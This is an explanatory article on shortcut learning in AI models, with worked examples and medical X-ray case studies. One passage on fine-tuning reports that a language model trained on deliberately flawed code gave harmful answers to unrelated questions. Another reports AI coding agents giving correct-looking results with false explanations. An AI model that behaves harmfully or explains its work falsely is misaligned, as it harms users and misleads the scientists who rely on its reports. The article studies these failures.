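# Shortcut learning as a barrier to using AI in safety-critical and scientific work

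## What a shortcut is, and why some uses tolerate it less than others

Shortcut learning is a fault in which a machine-learning model reaches right answers by relying on a feature that merely accompanies them in its data. A model that sorts photographs of animals may recognise cows by the grass they stand on, and then fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Researchers have found this fault in medicine, driving, industry and the natural sciences, and it persists in newer systems. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) describes reliance on shortcuts as a major obstacle to the safety and reliability of large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

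### Training, testing and the definition

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs match the known answers for a set of examples, called the training data. Developers don't specify how the model should get from an image to an answer, so training settles on some decision rule that fits the examples. To check the rule, developers usually set aside a random part of the data before training and count how often the finished model gets those cases right. This is called a same-distribution test because the held-out cases come from the same source as the training cases, such as the same scanners, hospitals or photographers. The data may look different in use, because a hospital buys new machines or a car drives in snow for the first time. A difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is later used on is called a distribution shift.

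*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer" to harder conditions, such as those of the real world. The paper reaches this definition by narrowing down the set of all possible decision rules. Only some rules fit the training data. Some of those overfit, so they fail a same-distribution test, which uses held-out cases from the same source. Shortcuts are the rules that pass this test but, unlike the intended rule, fail when the data change.

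In a toy experiment from the same paper, the training images showed stars only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. A small neural network easily sorted new images of this kind. When the researchers put the shapes in other places, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned location and ignored shape. At least three rules fit the training images: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the images indicated that shape was the intended rule. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the choice of intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder", although people tend to have firm expectations.

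Those expectations separate two kinds of feature. A core feature is one the model should use for the task, such as the lesion in a lung. A confounder is correlated with the right answer in the data but isn't part of what the task is about, such as the make of the scanner. A shortcut relies on a confounder. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) define this more formally in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. People declare some input features relevant to a task. Any correlation between the answer and one of the other input features is then spurious, and a shortcut appears when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. The status of a feature therefore depends on the task. In a photograph of a bird, the water in the background is a confounder if the model should judge the bird by its body, but a relevant feature if it should judge by habitat. Steinmann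 and colleagues also distinguish correlations that exist in the world from those created by careless data collection. Waterbirds do spend more time near water, whereas a photographer's signature might appear only on waterbird pictures because of how the dataset was collected. Better sampling would remove the correlation with the signature, but the correlation with water would remain in any sample that represents the world accurately.

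Researchers use the terms inconsistently. In causal inference, a confounder is a common cause of two things, and Steinmann and colleagues would prefer to reserve the word for that meaning. Many machine learning researchers use it more loosely, and the scanner is a confounder only in this looser sense, because it doesn't cause disease. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, list five research traditions that work on the same problem under different names and mostly cite work from within their own tradition. Researchers also haven't agreed on a formal definition, according to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), which proposes another one.

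### The horse that could not count

One name for shortcut learning, the Clever Hans effect, comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in Germany in the early 1900s. Its owner, Wilhelm von Osten, posed a question and Hans tapped out the answer with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested Hans under different conditions and reported the results in *Clever Hans*. With number cards, the horse was right in 98% of trials when the questioner knew the number and in 8% when nobody present knew it. With sums, it was right 29 times out of 31 when the questioner knew the numbers and 3 times out of 31 when nobody did. With large blinders on, it was right 89% of the time when it could still see the questioner and 6% when it could not. Pfungst eventually found that questioners jerked their heads up very slightly, without knowing it, when the taps reached the right number, and that Hans was responding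 to this movement. To confirm it, he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but did not move until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, found a counterpart in software. An image classifier with excellent test accuracy was recognising many horses by a source tag in the corner of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried the tag, but nobody had noticed it in the collection of 9,963 images. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from car to horse.

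### A worked example with four groups

Suppose a hospital has two X-ray scanners. Scanner A is in the outpatient clinic and scanner B is on the wards, so most images from A show healthy lungs and most from B show disease. Real pneumonia detectors have picked up hospital markers in much the same way, but the following breakdown of 1,000 images is invented.

| | Scanner A | Scanner B |
|---|---|---|
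| Healthy | 490 | 10 |
| Ill | 10 | 490 |

Each cell is a group, meaning all the cases with the same true answer and the same confounder value. A rule that ignores the lungs and answers "healthy" for every scan from scanner A and "ill" for every scan from scanner B would be right on 980 of 1,000 held-out cases with the same mix, or 98%. A careful evaluator might split this figure by diagnosis and would find nothing wrong, because the rule correctly labels 490 of the 500 ill patients and 490 of the 500 healthy ones, also 98% each. The fault shows only when the evaluator splits the cases by scanner as well, since the rule is right for every case in two of the groups and wrong for every case in the other two.

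Two measures capture this. Average group accuracy is the mean of the accuracies in all groups, each group counting equally:

(100% + 0% + 0% + 100%) / 4 = 50%

The rule would also score 50% on a test set with four groups of equal size, the same as a coin toss. Worst-group accuracy is accuracy in the group where the model does worst, which here is 0%. After a distribution shift, a model can do more harm than its average accuracy suggests. If the hospital scraps scanner B and sends everyone through A, the rule will label every patient healthy. With one patient in ten ill, it would still be right 90% of the time but miss every case of disease.

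Few models rely on the confounder alone. The next table compares the scanner rule with two other invented models. One uses only the lesion and makes some mistakes everywhere, and the other uses both features.

| Model | Same mix as training | Average group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner only | 98% | 50% | 0% |
| Lesion only, 90% right in every group | 90% | 90% | 90% |
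| Mixed, 99% right in the large groups and 60% in the small ones | 98.2% | 79.5% | 60% |

The model that relies only on the lungs scores lowest on the ordinary test, so a developer who chose by that score would discard it. The mixed model is the realistic one. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a standard image model to tell waterbirds from landbirds on 4,795 pictures, only 56 of which showed waterbirds against land. Its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in its worst group. Another model classified hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where few of the blond people were men. Its accuracy was 94.8% on average and 41.1% in its worst group.

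Both group measures work only if somebody suspected the confounder and recorded it for each case. A hospital that doesn't record which scanner it used cannot fill in the first table. The small groups also have few cases in the test set. With ten ill patients from scanner A, a single error changes that group's accuracy by ten percentage points, and Delzer and Bender found that having so few cases made the choice between models unreliable.

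### What an error costs

The scanner rule's 98% accuracy would be good enough for sorting holiday photographs, because the owner can see a misplaced picture and move it. In safety-critical uses, an error can injure someone, perhaps permanently. The errors in the X-ray example include ten ill patients from the outpatient clinic, all of whom go home with an all-clear. An accurate reading of the image would have helped these patients most, because nobody had expected to find anything. For everyone else, the model adds nothing to what the staff could have inferred from the name of the scanner. A model with the same 2% error rate but with errors scattered at random would be less dangerous, because errors from a shortcut affect the same kind of patient every time and can suddenly multiply when the mix of patients changes.

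Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, count medical imaging, autonomous driving and industrial quality control among the fields where robustness is essential. Medicine is especially vulnerable to shortcuts. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) notes that people expect a medical model to work across institutions, populations and devices, and that scanner artefacts, imaging protocols and hospital routines are common sources of shortcuts. The usual safeguard is to restrict a system to stated operating conditions, the circumstances in which people may use it, such as one type of scanner and adult patients only. In driving and aviation, these conditions are called the operational design domain.

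In science the harm is different, because the output is a claim about the world. Hogg and Villar (2024), in *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?*, note that machine learning researchers judge a model by its performance on held-out data, while natural scientists also want an explanation of the data that fits with other well-supported theories. They recall that Ptolemy's model of the planets predicted held-out observations as accurately as Kepler's, and that Kepler's won acceptance because it agreed with heliocentrism and Newtonian gravity. By the scientific standard, a right answer for the wrong reason is a failure even if nobody is hurt and the data distribution never shifts. If the X-ray study had concerned a disease with no known trace in the lungs, its 98% accuracy would have looked like the discovery of such a trace, and that claim would have been false. The danger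 is a practical one. In *Clever Materials* (2026), models working from proxies such as author identity or publication date rivalled conventional ones at predicting some material properties.

Not all scientific work makes a claim of this kind. Hogg and Villar accept hypotheses from any process, provided that experiments can test them. *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (2026) also allows predictive models to screen candidates or imitate slow simulations without being faithful to the mechanism, so long as nobody presents the prediction as an explanation. A chemist who lets a flawed model choose which hundred compounds to test first may waste some weeks in the laboratory, but the experiments will still show whether those compounds work. Tolerance for shortcuts therefore varies even within a discipline, depending on how people use the answer and how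 they check it afterwards.

### Removing a shortcut or knowing its limits

People still disagree about whether developers must remove a shortcut before a system goes into use or only need to know its limits.

Removing every shortcut may be impossible. *Shortcuts*, a plain-language companion to the 2020 paper published in The Gradient, says the field will probably never fully solve shortcut learning, because models always base their decisions on reduced information. If so, requiring complete removal would rule out nearly every model, including some that outperform the people they assist.

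However, a model's limits are hard to know. According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), shortcuts are difficult to anticipate because the patterns a system exploits often match no human concept. A known limit also helps only if staff can act on it. The mixed model in the table does badly on ill patients from scanner A, but staff can't exclude those patients in advance, because the hospital doesn't yet know who is ill. They can only exclude a scanner. If they use the model only on scanner A, it still misses 40% of the ill patients there. Restricting the model that looks only at the scanner to one machine wouldn't help, because it gives everyone scanned on the same machine the same answer.

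In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) requires a scientific claim either to hold generally or to state its limits. Eulig asked AI coding agents to find a way to distinguish two kinds of particle in a simulated detector. In 7 of 28 runs, the result looked right but the reasoning behind it was wrong. Stating the limits was not enough to fix this, because an agent could be honest about where its result held and still give a false explanation of why.

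Removing a shortcut also often requires knowing about it in advance. The method in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* edits the shortcut feature in an input and combines the model's answers across the edited versions. It needs no retraining, but the user must already know what the shortcut is and which values it can take.

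## How training produces shortcuts and ordinary tests miss them

A model can learn a shortcut only if its data contain a confounder, and ordinary ways of collecting data supply plenty of them.

### How confounders enter the data

The most general source of shortcuts is the selection of cases. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* traces every correlation that arises in sampling to this selection, because collectors don't draw cases completely at random from the world. Suppose a researcher takes X-rays of ill people from a hospital ward and X-rays of healthy people from a screening programme. The ill people will probably be older, and more of them will be lying down. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) mentions COVID-19 detectors that relied on this difference in posture.

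Equipment and treatment can leave traces in medical images that a model uses as shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that recognised which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token in the image, and combined this with that hospital's pneumonia rate. An X-ray of a collapsed lung may include the tube a doctor has already inserted to drain it, so a model can score well by finding tubes but miss the patients who still need one.

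Sometimes the confounder records somebody's judgement. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied strongly on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph doesn't show, so the ink carried real information. The ink would be missing in use, when the model has to help make the judgement before a doctor has marked the lesion. In text, the examples contain the wording habits of the people who write and label them. Geirhos and colleagues mention a language model that found the correct line of argument more often than chance by checking for the word "not".

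### Why even an ideal learner takes the shortcut

Standard training minimises average error, so a rare kind of case counts for little. A small calculation shows what follows. Take a task with two equally common answers, ill and healthy, and two clues. The core feature is a shadow in the lung, which points to the right answer in 85% of cases. The confounder is the scanner, which points to it in 98%. Assume that the clues err independently of each other. Out of 1,000 cases, the expected numbers are:

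| | Scanner right | Scanner wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow right | 833 | 17 |
| Shadow wrong | 147 | 3 |

The scanner and the shadow point to different answers in 164 cases, and the scanner is right in 147 of them. A learner that switched from the scanner to the shadow would correct 17 errors and make 147 new ones.

The best way to combine independent clues is a weighted vote, in which each clue's weight is the logarithm of its odds of being right:

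Shadow: ln(0.85 / 0.15) ≈ 1.73

Scanner: ln(0.98 / 0.02) ≈ 3.89

Each clue adds its weight to the total if it points to illness and subtracts it if it points to health. A positive total means "ill". When the clues disagree, the scanner outweighs the shadow by 2.16, so the shadow never changes the answer, only the confidence, which is about 99.6% when the clues agree and 90% when they don't. No rule using these two clues can be right more than 98% of the time, so a cleverer algorithm would give the same answers.

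At another hospital, the scanner may have a different relationship to the diagnosis:

| Scanner points to the right answer | Accuracy of the best rule from the first hospital | Accuracy of the shadow alone |
|---|---|---|
| 98% of cases | 98% | 85% |
| 50% of cases | 50% | 85% |
| 10% of cases | 10% | 85% |

The stated confidence also becomes wrong. In the last row, the rule still gives 99.6% confidence when the clues agree, but it is right in only 39% of those cases. Retraining at that hospital wouldn't make the rule rely mainly on the lung shadow either. The scanner's weight would become ln(0.1 / 0.9) ≈ −2.20, which is still larger in magnitude than the shadow's weight, so the new rule would still depend mainly on the scanner but treat it as evidence for the opposite diagnosis.

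A held-out test at the first hospital gives no warning of this. A random split puts the same selection, equipment, treatment and labelling on both sides, so the scanner is right in about 98% of the test cases too, and the combined rule beats the shadow by 98% to 85%. (Data leakage, such as near-copies of training cases in the test set, can inflate the score further, but the problem arises without it.)

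The confounder outweighs the core feature here because the core evidence is weak. Three independent core features of the same quality, all indicating the same answer, would have a total weight of 5.20, which is more than the scanner's. In some tasks the core feature completely determines the answer, as hair colour does when the task is to decide whether somebody is blond. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, point out that the ideal predictor for such a task ignores the confounder. Trained networks rely on it anyway, so the data can't fully explain why they do.

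### What neural networks add

Puli and colleagues reproduced the problem in a simple model, a weighted sum of 300 numbers. One number gave the right answer every time. Another was a shortcut that agreed with the answer in 90% of the training cases but only 10% of the test cases, and its values were ten times as large as the first number's. The remaining 298 were random noise. After training on 1,000 cases, the model classified all of them correctly but got fewer than 40% of the test cases right. It had relied on the shortcut where the shortcut matched the answer, and had fitted the hundred or so exceptions using chance patterns in the noise.

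Many settings of the weights would have fitted all 1,000 cases. Gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps, tends towards the setting that separates the two answers with the smallest weights overall. Because the shortcut's values were large, even a small weight on it had a large effect on the answer. Using the shortcut and fitting its exceptions with noise therefore took less total weight than relying on the core feature.

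Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple rules among those that fit the data. Shah and colleagues (2020) demonstrated it with pictures that joined a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 to a photograph of a truck, so either half was enough to tell the classes apart. The networks relied entirely on the digit, and swapping the vehicle had no effect. Larger networks and combinations of networks behaved the same way. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the experiment and also reports networks that do use the vehicle half, so ignoring it isn't inevitable.

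Networks learn shortcuts partly because of the order in which they learn patterns. According to research collected in *Position* (2026), they first learn differences between the averages of the classes, then how features vary together, and only later more intricate patterns. A scanner that makes every image slightly brighter shifts the average, whereas the outline of a lesion is a more intricate pattern. *Position* also gives another possible explanation, that training favours the most frequent patterns and simple patterns happen to be common, either in nature or because of how the data were collected.

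*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for the shortcut to dominate early learning in a simple linear model:

shortcut strength × (2 × agreement − 1) > core strength

Strength is the size of a feature's values, and agreement is the share of training cases in which the shortcut points to the right answer. To dominate, the shortcut needs to be only 1.04 times as strong as the core feature at 98% agreement, but five times as strong at 60%. A confounder can therefore dominate by being conspicuous or by being reliable, and scanner marks are often both.

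The optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, also affects whether a model learns a shortcut. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared standard stochastic gradient descent with Muon, a newer optimiser that learns features more evenly, on digit images containing a pixel that gave away the label. When the pixel was faint, the standard method's simplicity bias helped, because the digit was the more prominent feature. When the pixel was bright, Muon did better. A developer who doesn't know how prominent the confounder is can't tell which optimiser to choose.

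Simplicity bias explains why a network starts with the shortcut, and Bayat and colleagues show how memorisation prevents its errors on the exceptions from correcting it later. In their example, most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand, so a model that has learned the background gets only the few cows on sand and camels on grass wrong. In a simulation without any individual detail in the pictures, these errors eventually led the model to rely on the animal, and it then handled new exceptions well. When the researchers added random details unique to each picture, the model used them to memorise the exceptions. Training error fell to zero, so no errors remained to teach the model to use the animal. They also proved, for a linear model under stated conditions, that such a model labels every training case correctly but labels almost every new case by its background.

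Larger models have more capacity to memorise. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of different widths to recognise blond hair, giving small groups extra weight in training. The narrowest network's worst-group error was 12.4% on the training data and 25.6% on the test data. The widest networks made no training errors, but their worst-group test error exceeded 60%, even though their average test error was lower than the narrowest network's. Without the extra weight, networks of every size did badly in their worst group. In a simulation with groups of equal size, using a larger model did not increase worst-group error.

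Memorisation isn't always complete. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) examined a classifier of waterbirds and landbirds that was right on about 97% of the training pictures in each large group, but on only 48% and 70% in the two small ones. A developer who split the training accuracy by group would have noticed the fault. Disabling up to three of the network's channels changed training accuracy by as much as 12 percentage points in the small groups but by at most about 2 in the large ones, which suggests that a few components stored much of what the network had memorised.

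### Underspecification

In the scanner example, every good learner ends up with the same fault. D'Amour and colleagues studied a different situation, in which one training procedure can return many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. They call such a procedure underspecified.

To test for this, they trained the same model repeatedly, changing only seemingly unimportant details. They made 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in the random seed, which determines chance elements of training such as the starting weights. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger model, from one pretrained starting point, varying only the random choices in the final stage of training. They ran all the copies on the usual held-out test and on stress tests, which included artificially degraded images and ObjectNet, a collection of photographs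 of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in percentage points.

| Test | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard held-out test | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated images | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores differed more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on the standard test. A copy's standard score didn't reliably predict its score on the degraded images, so picking the copy with the best standard score would have been little better than choosing at random.

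D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in a medical model. They trained ten copies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies differed more on the 287 images from the new camera than on the 3,712 images in the standard test, and the increase was larger than the smaller sample would explain (p = 0.007). Two copies were almost equally well calibrated on the four familiar cameras, meaning that their stated probabilities matched the real frequencies of disease about equally well, but their calibration diverged on the new camera.

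A wide spread shows that the held-out test left important behaviour undetermined, so a hospital that buys one copy gets whichever behaviour its random seed produced. The spread doesn't prove that any one copy relied on a shortcut, because models can perform differently on blurred or unfamiliar images for other reasons.

### What data from one source cannot show

In the stars-and-moons experiment, ten million more pictures of the same kind would still have supported the shape and location rules equally, because both fitted every picture.

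D'Amour and colleagues give a parallel from epidemiology. Early in an epidemic, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is how many days that person stays infectious. A β of 0.5 with a D of 5 days gives growth of 0.3 per day, and so does a β of 0.4 with a D of 10 days, so early case counts can establish the growth rate but not which pair produced it. In a simulation, pairs that fitted the early counts equally well predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. Epidemiologists narrow down the pair with outside information, such as measurements of how long patients carry the virus.

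Real confounders usually have some exceptions, and a larger dataset contains more of them. Whether this helps depends on which feature predicts better. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest message from which somebody could reconstruct all the training answers. The message has to describe the rule and then correct the rule's mistakes:

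total length = bits to describe the rule + number of cases × bits of correction per case

With few cases, the best choice is the rule with the shortest description, but with many, the choice depends on how many bits are needed to correct each rule's errors. In the scanner example, the scanner rule is right 98% of the time and needs about 0.14 bits of correction per case, while the core rule is right 85% of the time and needs about 0.61, so every additional case further favors the scanner rule. If the core feature were always right, but its rule took 1,400 more bits to describe, the core rule would become the better choice at about 10,000 cases.

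Marty and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits in which colour was a simple but unreliable clue. Networks trained on small datasets relied on colour, while those trained on larger ones relied on the digit's shape. In a second version, each image carried a watermark that was hard to learn but predicted the answer better than the shape did. Networks then relied on the shape at moderate dataset sizes and switched to the watermark as the data grew. Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The theory assumes cleanly separate features, which real images seldom have, but it explains why collecting more data from the same source makes networks drop some shortcuts and rely more on others.

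Data from a second source can show which clue is unstable, provided that somebody has recorded where each case came from. Suppose that at a second hospital the shadow is again right in 85% of cases, but the scanner's accuracy falls to 70%. If the hospitals pool equal numbers of cases and remove the hospital names, the scanner is right in 84% of them, and the pool looks exactly like data from a single hospital with an 84% scanner. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) shows more generally that where different sources could mix into identical training data, nobody can recover the stable features without a further assumption. *ZIN* (2022) proves that a developer cannot reconstruct the missing names from the answers or the order of the records alone.

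The sources also have to differ in the right ways. In one simulation in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025), two sets of features looked equally stable across two sources, and adding a third source distinguished them. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) shows that when the sources are not diverse enough, removing spurious correlations is statistically impossible with any algorithm. For example, data from ten hospitals that all use the same portable scanner on their wards cannot show whether a model relies on that scanner. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) adds that the wrong set of features would also look stable if a confounder exactly compensated for a core feature that the model left out. Training methods that directly use differences between sources have the same limits.

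An intervention removes the correlation at its source. If a hospital assigned patients to scanners by coin toss, the scanner would agree with the diagnosis half the time, and its weight would be ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0. Where random assignment is impractical, developers can use causal knowledge instead. A radiologist knows without any data that scanners don't cause pneumonia, and can tell the developers to treat the scanner as a confounder. This works only for confounders that someone has thought of.

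### How pretraining and fine-tuning pass shortcuts on

Most developers today start with a model that someone else has pretrained on a huge general collection of images or text. They then fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller set for their own task. Marty and colleagues see a benefit in this, since a pretrained model already contains much of what a complicated core rule needs and can learn that rule from fewer new cases. However, the model also retains correlations from pretraining data that the developers have never seen. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) treats these as an unobserved confounder, which influences the model's answers although it can't be detected in the fine-tuning data.

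D'Amour and colleagues measured how much chance affects pretraining and fine-tuning. They pretrained the language model BERT five times on the same text and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The resulting models matched human judgements about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then had the models rate whether sentences about a profession were closer to "a woman" or "a man", and compared the ratings with the share of women in that profession. This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The random seeds in both stages influenced how strongly a model relied on gender, which was almost impossible to tell from its ordinary test score.

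Fine-tuning doesn't necessarily remove behavior a model learned in pretraining. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, studied an image model pretrained on everyday photographs. Attention heads determine which parts of an image feed into the model's next step, and one of this model's heads concentrated on text in the corner of 123 out of 200 chest X-rays. After the researchers fine-tuned the entire network on X-rays, the head still did so in 121 of those 123.

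The evidence that the diagnoses depended on this text is weaker. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi disabled the head in a classifier fine-tuned for X-ray diagnosis, the prediction changed for 4.9% of the affected images and 5.2% of the others. Disabling three such heads together made no clearer difference. They conclude that other components carry the same information. The result would look the same if the classifier did not use the text, so the experiment shows that attention to the text persisted but does not show that a shortcut persisted.

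Fine-tuning can also introduce a shortcut. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on insecure computer code and found that it then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. This didn't happen when they presented the same code as teaching material. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference to how the data was produced. The instructions for producing the code had asked for hidden flaws, as if from a malicious programmer, so every example combined the task with a malicious character.

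Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also explain mathematically why the unwanted trait can become so strong. Each training example pushes the model's weights in some direction. The pushes that teach the task vary, because one example contains a flaw in a database query and another a password written into the program. The pushes towards the malicious character all point the same way, so they add up. The researchers prove that the main direction of the total change approximates the trait if the trait is consistent across examples, the task is varied, and the combination of the two is surprising to the pretrained model. If these conditions don't hold, the proof does not apply. In their own experiment, they fine-tuned a model on financial advice from right-leaning Reddit posts, and its answers on unrelated political topics moved to the right.

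## Medicine: from image classifiers to general models

Between 2018 and 2021, four studies of X-ray classifiers showed that medical models readily learn shortcuts. All four tested research models on stored images, so no patient's care depended on the results. They mostly report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1.0.

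### Pneumonia and the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a patient-care network in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The researchers trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They used the Indiana images for external validation, which means testing a finished model on data from a place that had no part in building it. The table gives each model's AUC on each test set.

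| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test, but within each hospital it was no better than the network trained there alone. Its advantage came from comparing patients across hospitals. Going by the overall pneumonia rates, about 73% of all pairs of one ill and one healthy patient in the pooled test set consist of an ill patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from the NIH. A rule that ranks patients by hospital gets all of these right. About 25% of pairs come from a single hospital, where the rule can only guess, and in the other 2% it is wrong:

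0.73 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0 ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues tried exactly this rule, which ignores the image, and measured an AUC of 0.861.

A network can apply the rule because X-rays contain clues to which hospital they came from. The team trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. The metal token in the corner helped, but cropping it out would have made little difference, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

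To test whether the difference in disease rates caused the shortcut, the researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on the pooled test | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
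| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal rates, the pooled test predicted performance in Indiana well. As the rates became more uneven, the networks did better on the pooled test, but their Indiana scores were lower in all four uneven sets. The researchers changed only the rates, so this is good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a clue.

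The Indiana scores are uncertain because only 39 images there showed pneumonia. The network trained on both hospitals had the highest Indiana score in the first table, so pooling may have helped somewhat, though the pooled test greatly exaggerated the benefit. Labelling caused part of the difference in disease rates, because Mount Sinai images were labelled positive even when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

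A model used in a single hospital can still rely on shortcuts. A network correctly distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays in all 6,254 test images, all taken with portable scanners. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The emergency images were also stored with inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only when they checked the images by hand.

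### Hip fractures and the circumstances of the scan

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, asked what a network can predict from a hip X-ray besides a fracture. Their dataset had 23,602 images from 9,024 patients, and 3% of the images showed a fracture. From the image alone, their models predicted all 20 variables they tried. The AUC was 1.00 for the model of scanner, 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, and 0.78 for the fracture itself.

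The researchers then tested the same fracture model on different sets of images. Each set combined the 207 test images with fractures and about as many without, chosen first at random and then to make the two groups of patients increasingly similar. If the groups match in age, falls and scanners, the model can't use these to tell them apart and has to rely on how the bone looks.

| How the researchers chose the cases without fractures | AUC |
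|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Same mix of age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also same mix of body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also same mix of scanners, departments and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

An AUC of 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58) is no better than guessing. The model had learned which patients tend to break a hip and how hospitals handle them, but apparently almost nothing about what a fracture looks like.

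Some of this information is medically sound, since an elderly patient who has just fallen is more likely to have a fracture. But the doctor already knows about the fall, and counts it twice if they treat the model's score as independent evidence. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image model's score with the patient data as if the two were independent, and got an AUC of 0.84. A single model trained on the image and the patient data together reached 0.86. The difference in AUC is small, but double counting also makes the doctor overconfident.

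The task doesn't require this shortcut. The same team repeated the matching test on a hip fracture model that Gale and colleagues had built in Australia, and its AUC was 0.99 on both the random and the fully matched tests. This evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks, because the Australian data included fewer variables to match.

### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) found that Gale's model detected 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. They call this problem hidden stratification: one label covers several medically different kinds of case, and the average hides the model's poor performance on one of them. Hidden stratification need not involve a shortcut; subtle fractures, for example, are also harder for people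 to see.

The team's best-known example does seem to involve a shortcut. Doctors insert tubes called chest drains to treat collapsed lungs. A radiologist on the team reviewed the errors of a network trained on the NIH chest X-rays and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then recorded whether each collapsed lung in the test set had a drain.

| Collapsed lungs in the test set | AUC |
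|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain (80% of cases) | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

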